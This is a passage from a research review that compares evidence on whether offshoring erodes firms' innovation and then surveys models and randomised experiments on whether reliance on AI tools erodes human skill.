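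As the Taiwanese firms offshored one product, they also moved some of their research effort to technologically similar products that the reform had not affected, and their patenting in those products rose. The estimated gain was smaller than the loss, but it leaves out any engineers who moved to other companies. A manager at one firm told the researchers that the firm had "built the chicken in China" and had to feed it with new products developed in Taiwan.

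Canadian firms cut their research overall. In *On the Negative Consequences of Low-Wage Offshoring for Innovation*, Gu, Lileeva and Trefler (2026) followed 6,024 manufacturers from 2002 to 2011. Canadian manufacturing employment fell by 22% over that period, almost exactly as much as in the United States. They looked at imported inputs, meaning goods that a firm bought abroad and had not made in 2000 or 2001. On average, inputs from low-wage countries, chiefly China and Mexico, rose from 1.8% to 4.6% of a firm's material costs.

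To isolate the effect of these imports, the researchers used the rapid improvement in the quality of Chinese goods, estimated from US import data. Firms that in 2002 bought mainly goods that China was learning to make well had a stronger reason to switch suppliers, whatever their own prospects. The researchers also used a measure of how common it already was for Canadian firms to buy each good from low-wage countries.

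Gu and colleagues estimate that the growth of low-wage offshoring reduced research and development (R&D) spending by 15% over the period. Roughly half of this came from firms that continued R&D but spent less on it. The rest came from fewer firms doing R&D, mainly because offshoring discouraged firms that had done none in 2002 from starting. Offshoring also reduced the firms' employment by 7%. It had almost no effect on the R&D they paid organisations outside Canada to do, so the firms had not simply moved the missing work to foreign contractors. The researchers project a 28% reduction by 2022, but this assumes that each further increase in imports had the same effect as before.

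Most of the loss was at firms that operated only in Canada. Among companies already doing research, spending fell by 10% at non-multinationals and rose by about 1% at multinationals. The estimate for multinationals is very imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from a 9% fall to an 11% rise.

In Denmark, firms that offshored took on more technical staff. Bernard and colleagues used a 2007 government survey, answered by 98% of the firms it was sent to, that asked whether they had moved activities abroad between 2001 and 2006. Of 4,161 firms, 380 had moved at least part of their core business, most often to the countries then joining the European Union or to China. Manufacturers that offshored and those that did not had started with similar shares of technology workers, a group that includes engineers, researchers, programmers and technicians. By 2008 these workers made up over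 18% of employment at the manufacturers that had offshored and about 13% at the others.

The number of technology workers at these firms rose, so their larger share of the workforce was not due only to the loss of production jobs. The researchers also used the growing export strength of the new EU members to predict which firms would offshore, and again found that offshoring increased technical employment, even after allowing for import competition.

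The Danish firms kept making the same products at home. Goods that a firm both made and imported accounted for 91% of the growth in the offshorers' imports. The version a firm made in Denmark was on average 81% more expensive than the one it imported. Once a firm began importing a product from one of these cheaper locations, it made less of that product in Denmark, and the price of the Danish version rose. Bernard and colleagues infer that the firms sent their cheaper models abroad and kept the advanced ones. The pump maker Grundfos, for instance, opened two factories in Hungary in 2000 and 2001 while it developed and produced pumps with digital monitoring at a Danish plant.

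The studies disagree partly because they cover different kinds of offshoring. The Canadian firms bought parts from abroad, the Taiwanese firms moved production of whole products to their own foreign subsidiaries, and the Danish firms split each product between a cheap foreign version and an expensive domestic one, so an engineer at Grundfos could still walk to a production line. Gu and colleagues also review earlier studies of rich countries, most of which found little effect on innovation. In Norway, research spending was unrelated to imports from low-wage countries, and in France, imports from China had no significant effect on patenting.

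Other studies examine competition from Chinese goods, which, unlike offshoring, firms do not choose. Bernard and colleagues report that these studies also conflict, finding less patenting in the United States but more innovation in Europe.

### Less able to invent, or less reason to

A firm that invents less after offshoring may have lost the capability, as Pisano and Shih predict, or it may have less incentive because invention is less profitable. The difference matters most if invention becomes more profitable again, because a firm that has lost the capability must rebuild it before it can resume research.

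Gu and colleagues set out the incentive explanation in a short model. A firm sells an old product and is trying to develop a better one. It chooses how hard to try, and *a* is its probability of success. If it succeeds it earns πH, the profit from the new product, and if it fails it earns πL, the profit from the old one. Research costs a²/2, so each further increase in the chance of success costs more than the last. The firm's expected profit is

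a × πH + (1 − a) × πL − a²/2

Raising *a* slightly brings in πH − πL, the extra profit from success, and costs *a*. The firm does best where the two are equal:

a* = πH − πL

Suppose a new product would earn $0.9 million and the old one earns $0.5 million. The firm chooses a 40% chance of success and spends $80,000 on research. Cheaper Chinese parts that suit the old product better than the new one then become available. Profit from the old product rises to $0.7 million and profit from the new one to $1.0 million. The gap between them narrows from $0.4 million to $0.3 million, so the firm chooses a 30% chance of success and cuts its research spending to $45,000, even though it earns more than before and its engineers are as good as ever.

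Cheap parts can also encourage research. If the new product would sell in much larger quantities, a saving on each unit is worth more, and πH might rise to $1.2 million. The gap would then be $0.5 million, and the firm would put more effort into research than it did at the start. Gu and colleagues expect this to be more common among multinationals, which fits their finding that the cuts were mainly at firms that were not multinationals.

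In their model, the difficulty of research is fixed. A loss of capability can be added by multiplying the cost of research by a number *c*, which rises above 1 when a firm loses know-how. The best choice becomes a* = (πH − πL)/c. The table applies this formula to the same firm, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Situation | πH | πL | c | Chance of success (a*) | Research spending | Expected profit |
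|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before offshoring | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 40% | 0.080 | 0.580 |
| Cheap parts mainly help the old product | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1 | 30% | 0.045 | 0.745 |
| Cheap parts mainly help the new product | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.825 |
| Know-how lost, no savings | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 30% | 0.060 | 0.560 |
| Know-how lost, equal savings on both products | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.33 | 30% | 0.060 | 0.760 |

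In both the second row and the last, the chance of success falls to 30% and profit rises, so an observer who sees only that research has declined can't tell them apart. If the cheap parts disappeared, the chance of success would return to 40% immediately for the firm in the second row, but would stay at 30% for the firm in the last row until it relearned what it had lost.

Gu and colleagues found that offshoring raised profits by about 0.4 percentage points of sales. This counts against the idea that foreign competitors had reduced the firms' research budgets, because competition would have lowered profits. It does not rule out a loss of know-how, as the last row shows. The firms that never started research are better evidence on that question. They account for much of the decline but had no research teams whose skills could fade, so incentives explain it more easily. Engineering studies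 describe the same incentive. In optoelectronics, the industry that makes parts such as camera sensors and fibre optics, Erica Fuchs and Randolph Kirchain found that offshoring made the older method of linking several simple chips so cheap that American firms did less work on putting every function on one chip.

The Taiwanese study tests the two explanations more directly by comparing product patents with process patents. If distance from the factory damages know-how, patents on manufacturing processes should fall most, because that research is most closely tied to production. If cheap Chinese labour lets a firm compete on price with its existing model, the firm should put off designing a replacement but keep adapting its processes to the new plant. Branstetter and colleagues found that a 10% increase in offshoring reduced product patents by about 4%. For process patents the estimate was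 about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude from these results, and from the rise in patenting on neighbouring products, that offshoring redirected the firms' inventive effort without destroying their ability.

Incentives are the better explanation of these results, but the test is less decisive than it looks. Within the margin of error, process patents could have fallen by up to 3%, which overlaps with the range for product patents. The Taiwanese firms also owned the Chinese factories whose exports the study tracked, so what their engineers learned there stayed within the company. Much of Pisano and Shih's argument concerns companies that hand production to an outside contractor, as the laptop brands did. Branstetter and colleagues argue that damage was most likely to appear in Taiwanese electronics, because its firms specialised in the gradual process improvements that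 depend most on manufacturing. They conclude that Americans have less to fear. This argument would be more persuasive if the firms had given up their factories altogether.

The Danish results also favour the incentives explanation, since firms that had become worse at developing products would have had little reason to hire more engineers. But the Danish firms had kept some production at home, so the results are weak evidence about firms that keep none. Of the studies described here, only Fort and Keller's work on location offers some indirect support for the capability explanation.

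If a firm's incentive to do research stays weak for long enough, the firm can lose the ability to do it. Gu and colleagues found that a firm's decision to do research tends to persist, and they estimate that offshoring lowered the long-run share of firms doing any research by 11.3%. A firm that closes its laboratory because research is no longer profitable will lose its researchers, and may be unable to reopen it even if research would be profitable again. This could be the start of what Cohen and Levinthal call lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a field can no longer judge when to return. The most useful evidence would come from firms that brought production back, or whose foreign suppliers became expensive again. If their research recovered within a year or two, that would show that incentives had been the main problem. None of these studies covers such a reversal.

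### What patents and research budgets miss

Patents and R&D spending provide little information about skill on the shop floor. Much of what a good machinist or line supervisor knows is tacit, so it does not appear in the written description of an invention that a patent contains. Companies also keep many manufacturing methods secret, and Gu and colleagues remark that Canadian firms are known for patenting very little. R&D spending does not measure how well a firm's workers can set up a machine or trace a fault.

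Suppose a firm closes its only factory, dismisses 200 production workers and hires 20 designers, who file more patents than the firm did before. Measured by patents or by the number of designers, the firm has become more innovative, but if its foreign supplier fails, it may be unable to make anything. A shortage of manufacturing skills delayed TSMC in Arizona, even though the United States has plenty of chip designers. To detect this kind of loss, researchers would need factory records, such as the share of output scrapped and the time taken to start a new line or to fix a breakdown without outside help.

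The studies are also poorly suited to detecting damage to a commons. Their main estimates compare firms, or products, within one country at the same time. If offshoring drove away a region's toolmakers and so reduced every local firm's innovation by 10%, and the firms that offshored lost a further 5%, the comparison would show a loss of about 5%, because the firms that stayed would be worse off too. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses effects that reach all firms, and argue from their model that these would make the decline larger. But the effects in their model work through prices and the entry of new firms, and the model does not include shared skills. This research therefore leaves Pisano and Shih's central claim, that offshoring also harms neighbouring firms, largely untested.

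Like the studies of aircraft and ship production, this research leaves out firms that closed. The Canadian sample includes only firms present in both 2002 and 2011, and the main Danish comparisons use only firms that survived the whole period. All three studies cover about a decade or less, whereas Pisano and Shih describe a decline among American computer makers that took around twenty years.

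## Mathematical models of skill loss and dependence on AI

No organisation has yet relied on language models for ten years and then stopped, so nobody has observed whether skills return afterwards. Researchers have instead written equations for how skill, AI use and output might affect one another, and worked out their consequences. Economists fitted a similar model of fading experience to shipbuilding and aircraft manufacturing, but they could estimate the rate of fading from production records, while most researchers modelling AI use have had to assume one.

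Mathematical models can supply a step missing from the verbal argument, though they cannot test its premises. Even if practice maintains skill and AI removes practice, the organisation may not end up worse off. That also depends on how much the AI adds, how much of that contribution relies on the user's skill, how quickly skill fades and returns, and who decides how much to delegate.

### Output now and skill later

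Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, consider a manager who decides what share of one worker's task to delegate to AI. In the April version of their paper, the worker's output is

y = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

Here u is the share of work delegated to AI and S is the employee's skill, measured as output without AI. The first term is the work the employee still does alone. The second is the delegated work, where α is what the AI contributes whoever uses it, β is how much the employee's skill improves the result, and γ is a penalty that grows as the manager delegates work less suited to AI.

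Suppose that α is 0.3, β is 1, γ is 0.2 and the manager delegates half the task. A fully skilled worker (S = 1) produces 1.00 without AI and 1.10 with it. If the worker's skill later falls to 0.7, output with AI falls to 0.80. This is a fifth less than the worker produced before using AI, even though the AI has not become less effective.

Skill changes according to a second equation:

rate of change of S = κ × ((1 − u) × S̄ − S)

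S̄ is the skill the worker would reach by doing the whole task alone, set at 1 in this example. Skill moves towards the share of the task that the worker still practises, at a speed κ. Caosun and Aral usually set κ at 0.3 a year, so skill covers half the remaining distance in about 2.3 years. With half the task delegated, output drops below its old level after about nine months, and skill falls to 0.7 after three years. If the manager changes nothing, skill approaches 0.5 and output approaches 0.60.

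### Accepting a loss that everyone can foresee

A manager who understood these equations and cared about the long run would reject the tool in this example. Delegation brings an immediate gain but a loss of skill that builds up over years, so the decision depends on how heavily the manager discounts the future. At a discount rate δ of 10% a year, output a year from now counts for about a tenth less than output today. When β is 1, the foreseeable loss of skill is equivalent to an immediate loss of κ/(κ + δ) for each unit of work delegated. At the usual settings this is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, which is more than the 0.3 the tool contributes.

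A better tool can be worth using even if it eventually lowers output. If α and γ are both 1, the best share to delegate is 12.5%. Output rises to 1.11 at first, falls below the no-AI level of 1.00 after about seven years and settles at 0.98. Discounted at 10% a year, total output is worth 10.16, compared with 10.00 without AI. Caosun and Aral call the permanent shortfall steady-state loss. Someone with full information can reasonably accept it in exchange for the earlier gains.

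Problems arise when the person who decides what share of the work to delegate has a shorter time horizon than the person who bears the loss. In the table, the tool stays the same and only the person who sets that share changes. The last column is discounted at the worker's rate of 10%, whoever sets the share.

| Who decides | Share delegated | Output at first | Output in the long run | Discounted total for the worker |
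|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| The worker, planning over about ten years | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| A manager, planning over about three years | 26% | 1.19 | 0.93 | 9.97 |
| A manager who ignores the future | 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 8.75 |

In the last two rows, the worker would have been better off without the tool, which Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap. With these numbers, the trap begins when the manager's discount rate passes 30% a year. Even a careful manager can cause this, because the boost comes during the manager's time in the post and most of the erosion comes later. Caosun and Aral therefore doubt that warning managers about skill loss would do much to prevent it. They suggest tying part of a manager's pay to how the team's skills develop in later years.

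They measure a worker's welfare by the worker's own output, which suits a freelancer better than a salaried employee. But they point out that the same conflict can arise between managers and long-term shareholders, in which case the calculation is about the organisation. Workers with patient managers can also fall into the trap if they value their skill for reasons unrelated to the firm, such as being able to find another job.

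The three-year manager reduces the worker's discounted total by only 0.3%, but skill falls from 1.00 to 0.74. The model contains no outages, so the lost skill affects the total only through assisted work. An organisation that had to work without the AI for a day would have 26% less skill to draw on, and the totals in the table don't include the resulting loss.

### Five kinds of deployment

Caosun and Aral vary α and β to sort uses of AI into five regions. The jobs in the table are their illustrations, which they have not measured. The last column applies their formulas to the example above, with β and γ set to 1 and the decision-maker's discount rate at 10%.

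| Region | What happens | Their illustration | Where it falls in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nobody adopts the AI | Plumbing, complex negotiations | α below 0.75 |
| II | Partial use, lower output in the long run | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting | α from 0.75 to 1.25 |
| III | Full automation, lower output in the long run | Customer service scripting | Absent; with γ at 0.15, α from 1.05 to 1.15 |
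| IV | Partial use, higher output in the long run | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI | α from 1.25 to 2.75 |
| V | Full automation, higher output in the long run | Data entry, templated letters | α above 2.75 |

Output rises on adoption in all four regions where the AI is used, so a manager cannot tell Region II from Region IV by the first year's figures. A better AI can also move a job from one region to another. In Region V the worker loses the skill entirely, but output is still higher than before, so whether this counts as a loss depends on whether the AI can fail.

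When β is above 1, skilled workers gain more from AI and use it more. Heavy use erodes their skill, which reduces their use and lets the skill recover, so workers with the same potential end up with the same level of skill. When β is below 1, the least skilled workers gain most. They delegate more and learn less, which gives them reason to delegate still more.

If this second feedback is strong enough, it can permanently separate workers by starting skill. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, where a worker's full potential is 5, those who start with skill below about 1.67 end at zero, and those who start above it reach 5. The result could therefore depend heavily on whether graduates get the tool in their first month or their third year. If the manager has a slightly shorter time horizon, the threshold rises, and a worker who would otherwise have become an expert can lose all skill.

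Firms have some control over β. A law firm, for example, can require associates to draft their own analysis before seeing the AI's. This is slower but makes the final document depend more on the associate's judgement. Caosun and Aral expect impatient managers to choose the faster design, because the benefits of the slower one come later.

### Why people who depend on AI may not go back

Caosun and Aral's model assumes that workers who give up AI can recover their skills just by resuming practice, which rules out one kind of hysteresis. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, instead asks whether people would give up AI once they have each lost skill and look to colleagues for guidance.

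Each person in this model works either alone or with AI. A person working alone earns an amount equal to their skill, which is 1 for an expert and 0 for someone who has lost all skill. A person working with AI earns b, regardless of skill. Skill rises towards 1 with unassisted practice and falls towards 0 with AI use. Each person occasionally looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy that colleague's way of working, with a higher probability if the colleague earns more.

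A population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1, because the first person to try it must earn more than the experts to attract imitators. If skill never faded, everyone would stop using AI as soon as b fell below 1. With fading skill and Lambiotte's standard settings, a fully dependent population stops only if b falls below about 0.32. Between these two thresholds, whether a population uses AI depends on whether it started out expert or dependent, even though the AI and its price are the same.

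The lower threshold depends on how well the first person to return to working alone can expect to do. Suppose, as Lambiotte does for illustration, that people reconsider about once a week and that skills adjust over about five weeks. The returner starts with no skill and sees only colleagues who use AI. Copying happens roughly half the time, so a typical attempt to work alone lasts about two weeks. That is too short to relearn much, and the returner's skill averages around 0.3 over the attempt.

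Meanwhile AI users occasionally look at the returner and may copy in the other direction. For independent work to spread, each returner must convert more than one colleague before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when the returner's average skill is higher than b. If earnings have only a slight influence on copying, the threshold is

ρ/(1 + ρ)

where ρ is twice the speed of relearning divided by how often people reconsider. In the illustration ρ is 2 × 1/5, or 0.4, which gives a threshold of 0.29. The figure of 0.32 is a little higher because earnings matter more at the standard settings, so the least skilled returners give up first and those who remain are better than average.

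The formula does not include the speed at which skill fades, because everyone in a fully dependent population has already lost their skill. Only the speed of relearning matters to someone returning to unassisted work. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49, so the AI needs to lose less of its value before the population recovers. Training people who are returning to unassisted work would therefore make recovery easier, while a tool that only slows the loss of skill would not.

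The speed at which skills fade matters earlier, while adoption is still partial. With b at 0.6, a population whose skills have adjusted to its habits tips towards full dependence once about 59% of people use AI. This threshold falls to 48% if skills fade twice as fast and rises to 71% if they fade half as fast.

The outcome also depends on who holds the remaining skill. Lambiotte simulated populations with the same proportion of AI users and the same average skill, and some returned to independent work while others became wholly dependent on AI. In one set of simulations, skill held by people still working without AI had about three times as much influence on the outcome as the same amount held by AI users, whose skill was still fading. An organisation that tests all its staff but reports only the average could miss this difference.

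### A period of low prices

In this model, a temporary rise in the AI's value can cause permanent dependence. To study this, Lambiotte has people ignore their colleagues and choose at random 2% of the times they reconsider, which leaves a few AI users even among experts. This brings the two thresholds closer together, to 0.82 and 0.48. The AI's value starts at 0.6, when few people use it, then rises to 1.2, as it might if a provider cut prices, and later returns to 0.6.

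On the illustrative timescale, the population returned to independent work in every simulation when the price cut lasted 15 weeks, and stayed dependent in every simulation when it lasted 17 weeks or more. Most people in the dependent population earned about 0.6 from work that had earned them nearly 1 before the price cut. The faster skills fade, the shorter the price cut needed to cause lasting dependence. It takes about 11 weeks if skills fade at four times the standard speed, and 37 weeks if they fade at a quarter of it.

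Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, independently reached a similar result a month earlier. They add the opposing effect of AI-assisted work losing value as more people produce similar things with similar tools. In one version of their model, a population switches to AI when the AI's basic benefit rises to about 0.93 and does not switch back until it falls to about 0.33. The closeness of 0.33 to Lambiotte's 0.32 is a coincidence, because Frigerio and colleagues then subtract up to 0.25 from the basic benefit to account for the similarity of AI-assisted work.

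In their model, fading skill produces two stable states only if an expert loses more by becoming fully deskilled than AI users lose from the sameness of their output when everybody uses AI. If the loss from sameness is larger, the population settles at partial adoption and there is no hysteresis. AI providers who made their systems' output more varied would therefore also make dependence harder to reverse, because they would weaken the only force that pushes people back to working without AI.

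Both models describe groups of people who copy each other and never plan ahead. This suits freelancers, students or open-source programmers better than a firm, where a manager can tell a whole department to work without AI for a quarter. If the AI is worth 0.6 and the staff have no skill left, then on Lambiotte's illustrative timescale the staff working alone would overtake the AI within five weeks, and the firm would make up its losses after about eleven. An employer that recognised this kind of lock-in could therefore end it with fairly small losses.

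At Caosun and Aral's speed of relearning, the firm would need about seven years to recover its losses from the same decision, and few managers would begin. If staff also kept reconsidering every week, the threshold for a spontaneous return would fall from 0.29 to about 0.01, so the AI would have to become almost worthless before anyone went back. How much to worry about hysteresis inside firms therefore depends heavily on whether professional skills return in weeks or in years.

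### Keeping people as a fallback

In all these models the AI never fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models an AI that sometimes fails, leaving the worker to do the task alone. It distinguishes improvements in capability, which make the AI's work better when it functions, from improvements in reliability, which make it function more often.

The firm decides how far to keep the worker engaged, for example by routing more of the work through that person or asking for closer review. They concentrate on workers who perform worse than the AI does when it functions. Engaging these workers lowers output today, and a firm does it only to have more skill available later. With *e* as the rate at which idle workers lose skill, *l* as the rate at which engaged workers learn and *f* as the probability that the AI fails, the engagement needed to hold skill steady is

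e/(e + l × f)

This share rises as failures become rarer. In the model, engaged workers learn partly by handling cases where the AI cannot be used, and a more reliable AI leaves them fewer such cases. It also does more of the routine work, so an idle worker's skill fades faster.

At the same time, the firm's reason for engaging workers weakens. The table uses rates from one of Singh and colleagues' examples, with *e* at 0.3 and *l* at 0.5. It assumes that the worker produces 0.6 alone and the AI produces 0.9. Engaging the worker fully would lower output from the AI's level by 5% of the gap between the two. The table leaves out wages.

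| How often the AI fails | Engagement that holds skill steady | Output given up now | Skill lost with no engagement | Output lost next period because of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 57% | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| 5% | 92% | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.004 |

With the unreliable AI, the firm should keep its worker in practice, because doing so gives up 0.005 now and saves 0.022 later. With the reliable AI, the firm should let the skill decline, because keeping the worker in practice would give up 0.013 to save 0.004. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, and Singh and colleagues' result adds a reason to expect that firms will not pay for it.

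It would not be a mistake for the firm in this example either, because the model counts a failure as one ordinary task done less well. The calculation would change for a bank that had to restore its payment system overnight, or for a company whose AI failed on every task in the same week. Such a firm would need to multiply the last column by the true cost of failing, which could be many times the value of the task.

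The rise in required engagement also depends on the assumption that people learn from failures. Singh and colleagues test other possibilities. If workers learn simply by being engaged alongside a functioning AI, the general formula gives the same required engagement at every level of reliability. With the rates above, about 38% would always be enough. An experiment could settle whether reviewing good AI work teaches as much as taking over from a broken system.

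When workers can easily change employers, firms have another reason to engage them in the work, because jobs that build skill attract applicants. Singh and colleagues find that this can change which workers get the practice. A firm that wants workers only as a fallback concentrates on the least skilled, who have the most to learn and whose added skill costs least in wages. A firm competing for staff may instead concentrate on people just below the AI's level, because added skill is worth most to them in the labour market. In that case, greater AI reliability can raise or lower engagement.

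In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) find two ways a stronger AI can lower productivity. People may put in less effort and so build less skill, but this reduces long-run output only if skill decays quickly. They may also cut back their effort before they know whether the AI's answer is good, which can lower output even if they lose no skill. A drop in a team's results after an upgrade would therefore not by itself show that the team had lost skill.

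### The assumptions behind the results

The models all assume that skill fades without use, but they differ greatly on how fast. Frigerio and colleagues cite research that puts the half-life of unused cognitive skills at weeks to months. Caosun and Aral's setting implies a half-life of 2.3 years, and Benkard's estimate for aircraft production implies one of about 17 months. These figures describe different things, and none comes from measuring people who write, program or analyse with AI. Several of the models also use one rate for both losing and regaining skill, although Lambiotte's results show that the two have separate effects.

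In these models, each person recovers lost skills alone. Someone who returns to working without AI in Lambiotte's model relearns at the same speed whether their colleagues are experts or beginners. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, so a team whose experienced members had left would probably relearn more slowly, and might never recover a routine that nobody remembered. In this respect, the models are likely to understate how hard it is for an organisation to return to working without AI.

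By contrast, the assumption that AI does not teach can make the model overstate the loss. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their results do not apply where using AI builds the skill in question, and that workers may gain other skills, such as system design, while losing fluency in routine coding. A small change to their skill equation shows how much teaching would be needed to prevent a long-run loss of output. In the first example, with half the work delegated, output eventually stays at or above its old level if skill settles at 0.9 or higher. This would require delegated work to maintain skill at least 80% as well as unassisted work does.

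In one version of the model in *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026), people who use a moderate amount of AI learn faster than people who use none. A group of low-skilled, fully dependent workers still appears, as long as those who delegate everything learn more slowly. The average effect on learning could therefore be positive while the heaviest users fall behind, so the relevant evidence is about how people use the tools.

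Most of the models also treat the AI's value as an external input. If that value rose above the value of expert work and stayed there, Lambiotte's dependent population would have no reason to regret its dependence. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm whose AI covers more tasks each year. In the main projection, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035. But by 2035 it has lost 41% of its capacity to do the work that AI does not cover, and by 2050 it has lost 79%. The dates depend on how fast AI absorbs expert knowledge, which Catrinescu describes as the model's least certain quantity. The gap between the two losses is more informative than the dates, because it shows how an organisation could lose much of its reserve skill while its output barely changed.

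Cai drops the assumption and lets the quality of AI depend on what workers do. AI learns from records of people's work, and people who delegate everything leave records that mostly repeat what the AI has already learned. Each worker ignores this effect, so together they use more AI than is good for them. Cai accepts that the mechanism is weaker where a machine can check its own answers, as in formal mathematics, and stronger in work such as legal analysis or clinical assessment, where the quality of a judgement becomes clear only later. In a related model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), good personal advice from AI can erode the general knowledge a society shares.

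## Experiments that take the AI away and test people alone

Most of the models assume that people learn nothing from work they do with AI. Researchers can test this by having some people practise a task with AI and others without it, then testing everyone without AI.

These experiments assign the AI at random, so the two groups should be alike on average in ability, motivation and anything else that affects the score, including things nobody measured. The difference between the groups' average scores therefore estimates the effect of having had the AI, with a wide margin of error when the groups are small. A simple comparison of users with non-users can mislead, because if weak students rely on AI more, users will score lower on average without it even if it had no effect on them.

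The comparison is with people who practised without AI, not with the same people earlier. If beginners who used AI score lower, they learned less, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

Because the tests differ, researchers often report results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how spread out people's scores are. A gain of 0.3 SD would move an average person above about 62% of the control group, the people who had no AI.

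### Losses after practising with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who were learning Trio, a Python programming library. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with it. One group had an AI assistant beside the editor that could see their code and write the whole solution on request, and the other group coded by hand. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the hand-coding group averaged 67%. The AI group finished the features about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily have been chance.

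The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which tested finding and explaining faults. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the experiment, suggests that the engineers without AI learned this skill by making and fixing more errors. A team that approves AI-written code relies on the same skill.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three short experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. For the last three problems, the assistant disappeared without warning. People who had used it solved 57% of those problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

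Some of that gap came from how the researchers screened participants. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a weak participant could solve three with the AI's help but not alone. Together with a separate attention check, this removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions to begin with. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been chance. The third experiment tested reading comprehension, and the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%).

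The largest of the experiments that found a loss took place in Turkish high schools, where Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the results. Pupils with ordinary access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They scored 127% higher in practice than pupils without AI, and the researchers detected no loss in the exam, but there was no comparable gain either. Even for this group, a teacher could not have judged from practice grades how much the pupils had learned.

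Few experimenters have waited long before testing people. Fan cites an exception, Barcaui (2025), who gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a subject. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

### Gains that outlasted the AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students who had been allowed to use AI while learning did better on a later test without it. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the sessions allowed AI. All the students took the test immediately afterwards. Those who had been allowed AI answered 63.5% of the questions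 correctly, compared with 56.3% for the others, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations.

A week later the students took another test and wrote a new essay, which nobody had told them to expect. The AI group still scored 3.9 percentage points (0.21 SD) higher on the test, and its unaided essays were 0.24 SD better. The 3.9-point lead was a little over half the size of the first gain, though its margin of error just includes zero.

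The earlier result slightly overstates the gain, because students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later figure doesn't have this problem.

Some working adults also did better on a test without AI if they had just used it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 people in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. AI raised the quality of the replies by 1.24 SD among people with little or no education beyond high school and by 0.83 SD among the better educated. Immediately afterwards, without AI, everyone had to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details of the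 case. The less educated participants who had used AI did 0.17 SD better than those who had not. The gain among the better educated was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Most of the improvement therefore disappeared when the tool was removed, but the people who had used it were no worse off. The follow-up concerned the case they had just worked on, so it shows that they had understood some of what they submitted, but not that they could diagnose a different problem alone. Cruces and colleagues do not treat it as a general test of skill.

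*Coach not crutch* (2025) reports that people who practised writing with AI wrote better without it a day later. In the interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz says that law students in a randomised trial who used AI early in their work also did better at a later stage, after they had lost access to it.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning, and found a gain of 0.19 SD (margin of error 0.08 to 0.29). This is evidence against the view that AI generally stops people learning. But the average is a poor guide to offices, because many researchers in this field test tutoring systems built to teach, whereas employers usually buy tools to get work finished.

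### Patent lawyers over three months

Most of the participants so far were beginners at the task and used AI for less than an hour. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months.

*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), an entry in a public trial register, describes a planned experiment. Researchers would randomly choose which lawyers received a specialised AI drafting assistant, with training, for both their daily work and the test tasks. The other lawyers would work as before. Near the start and again three months later, each lawyer would draft parts of a patent from an inventor's notes and then correct two sample drafts. Outside experts would grade the work without knowing who had used AI.

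*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that patent lawyers with an AI assistant wrote better drafts than those without, by 0.34 SD after 10 days and 0.38 SD after 90. Juniors, who had less than seven years' experience, improved most. At the end, all the lawyers corrected drafts without AI. Seniors who had used the assistant for three months scored 0.45 SD higher than seniors who had worked without it. Juniors who had used it showed no average gain, but their scores varied more, with some doing better and some worse. These details come from a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026).

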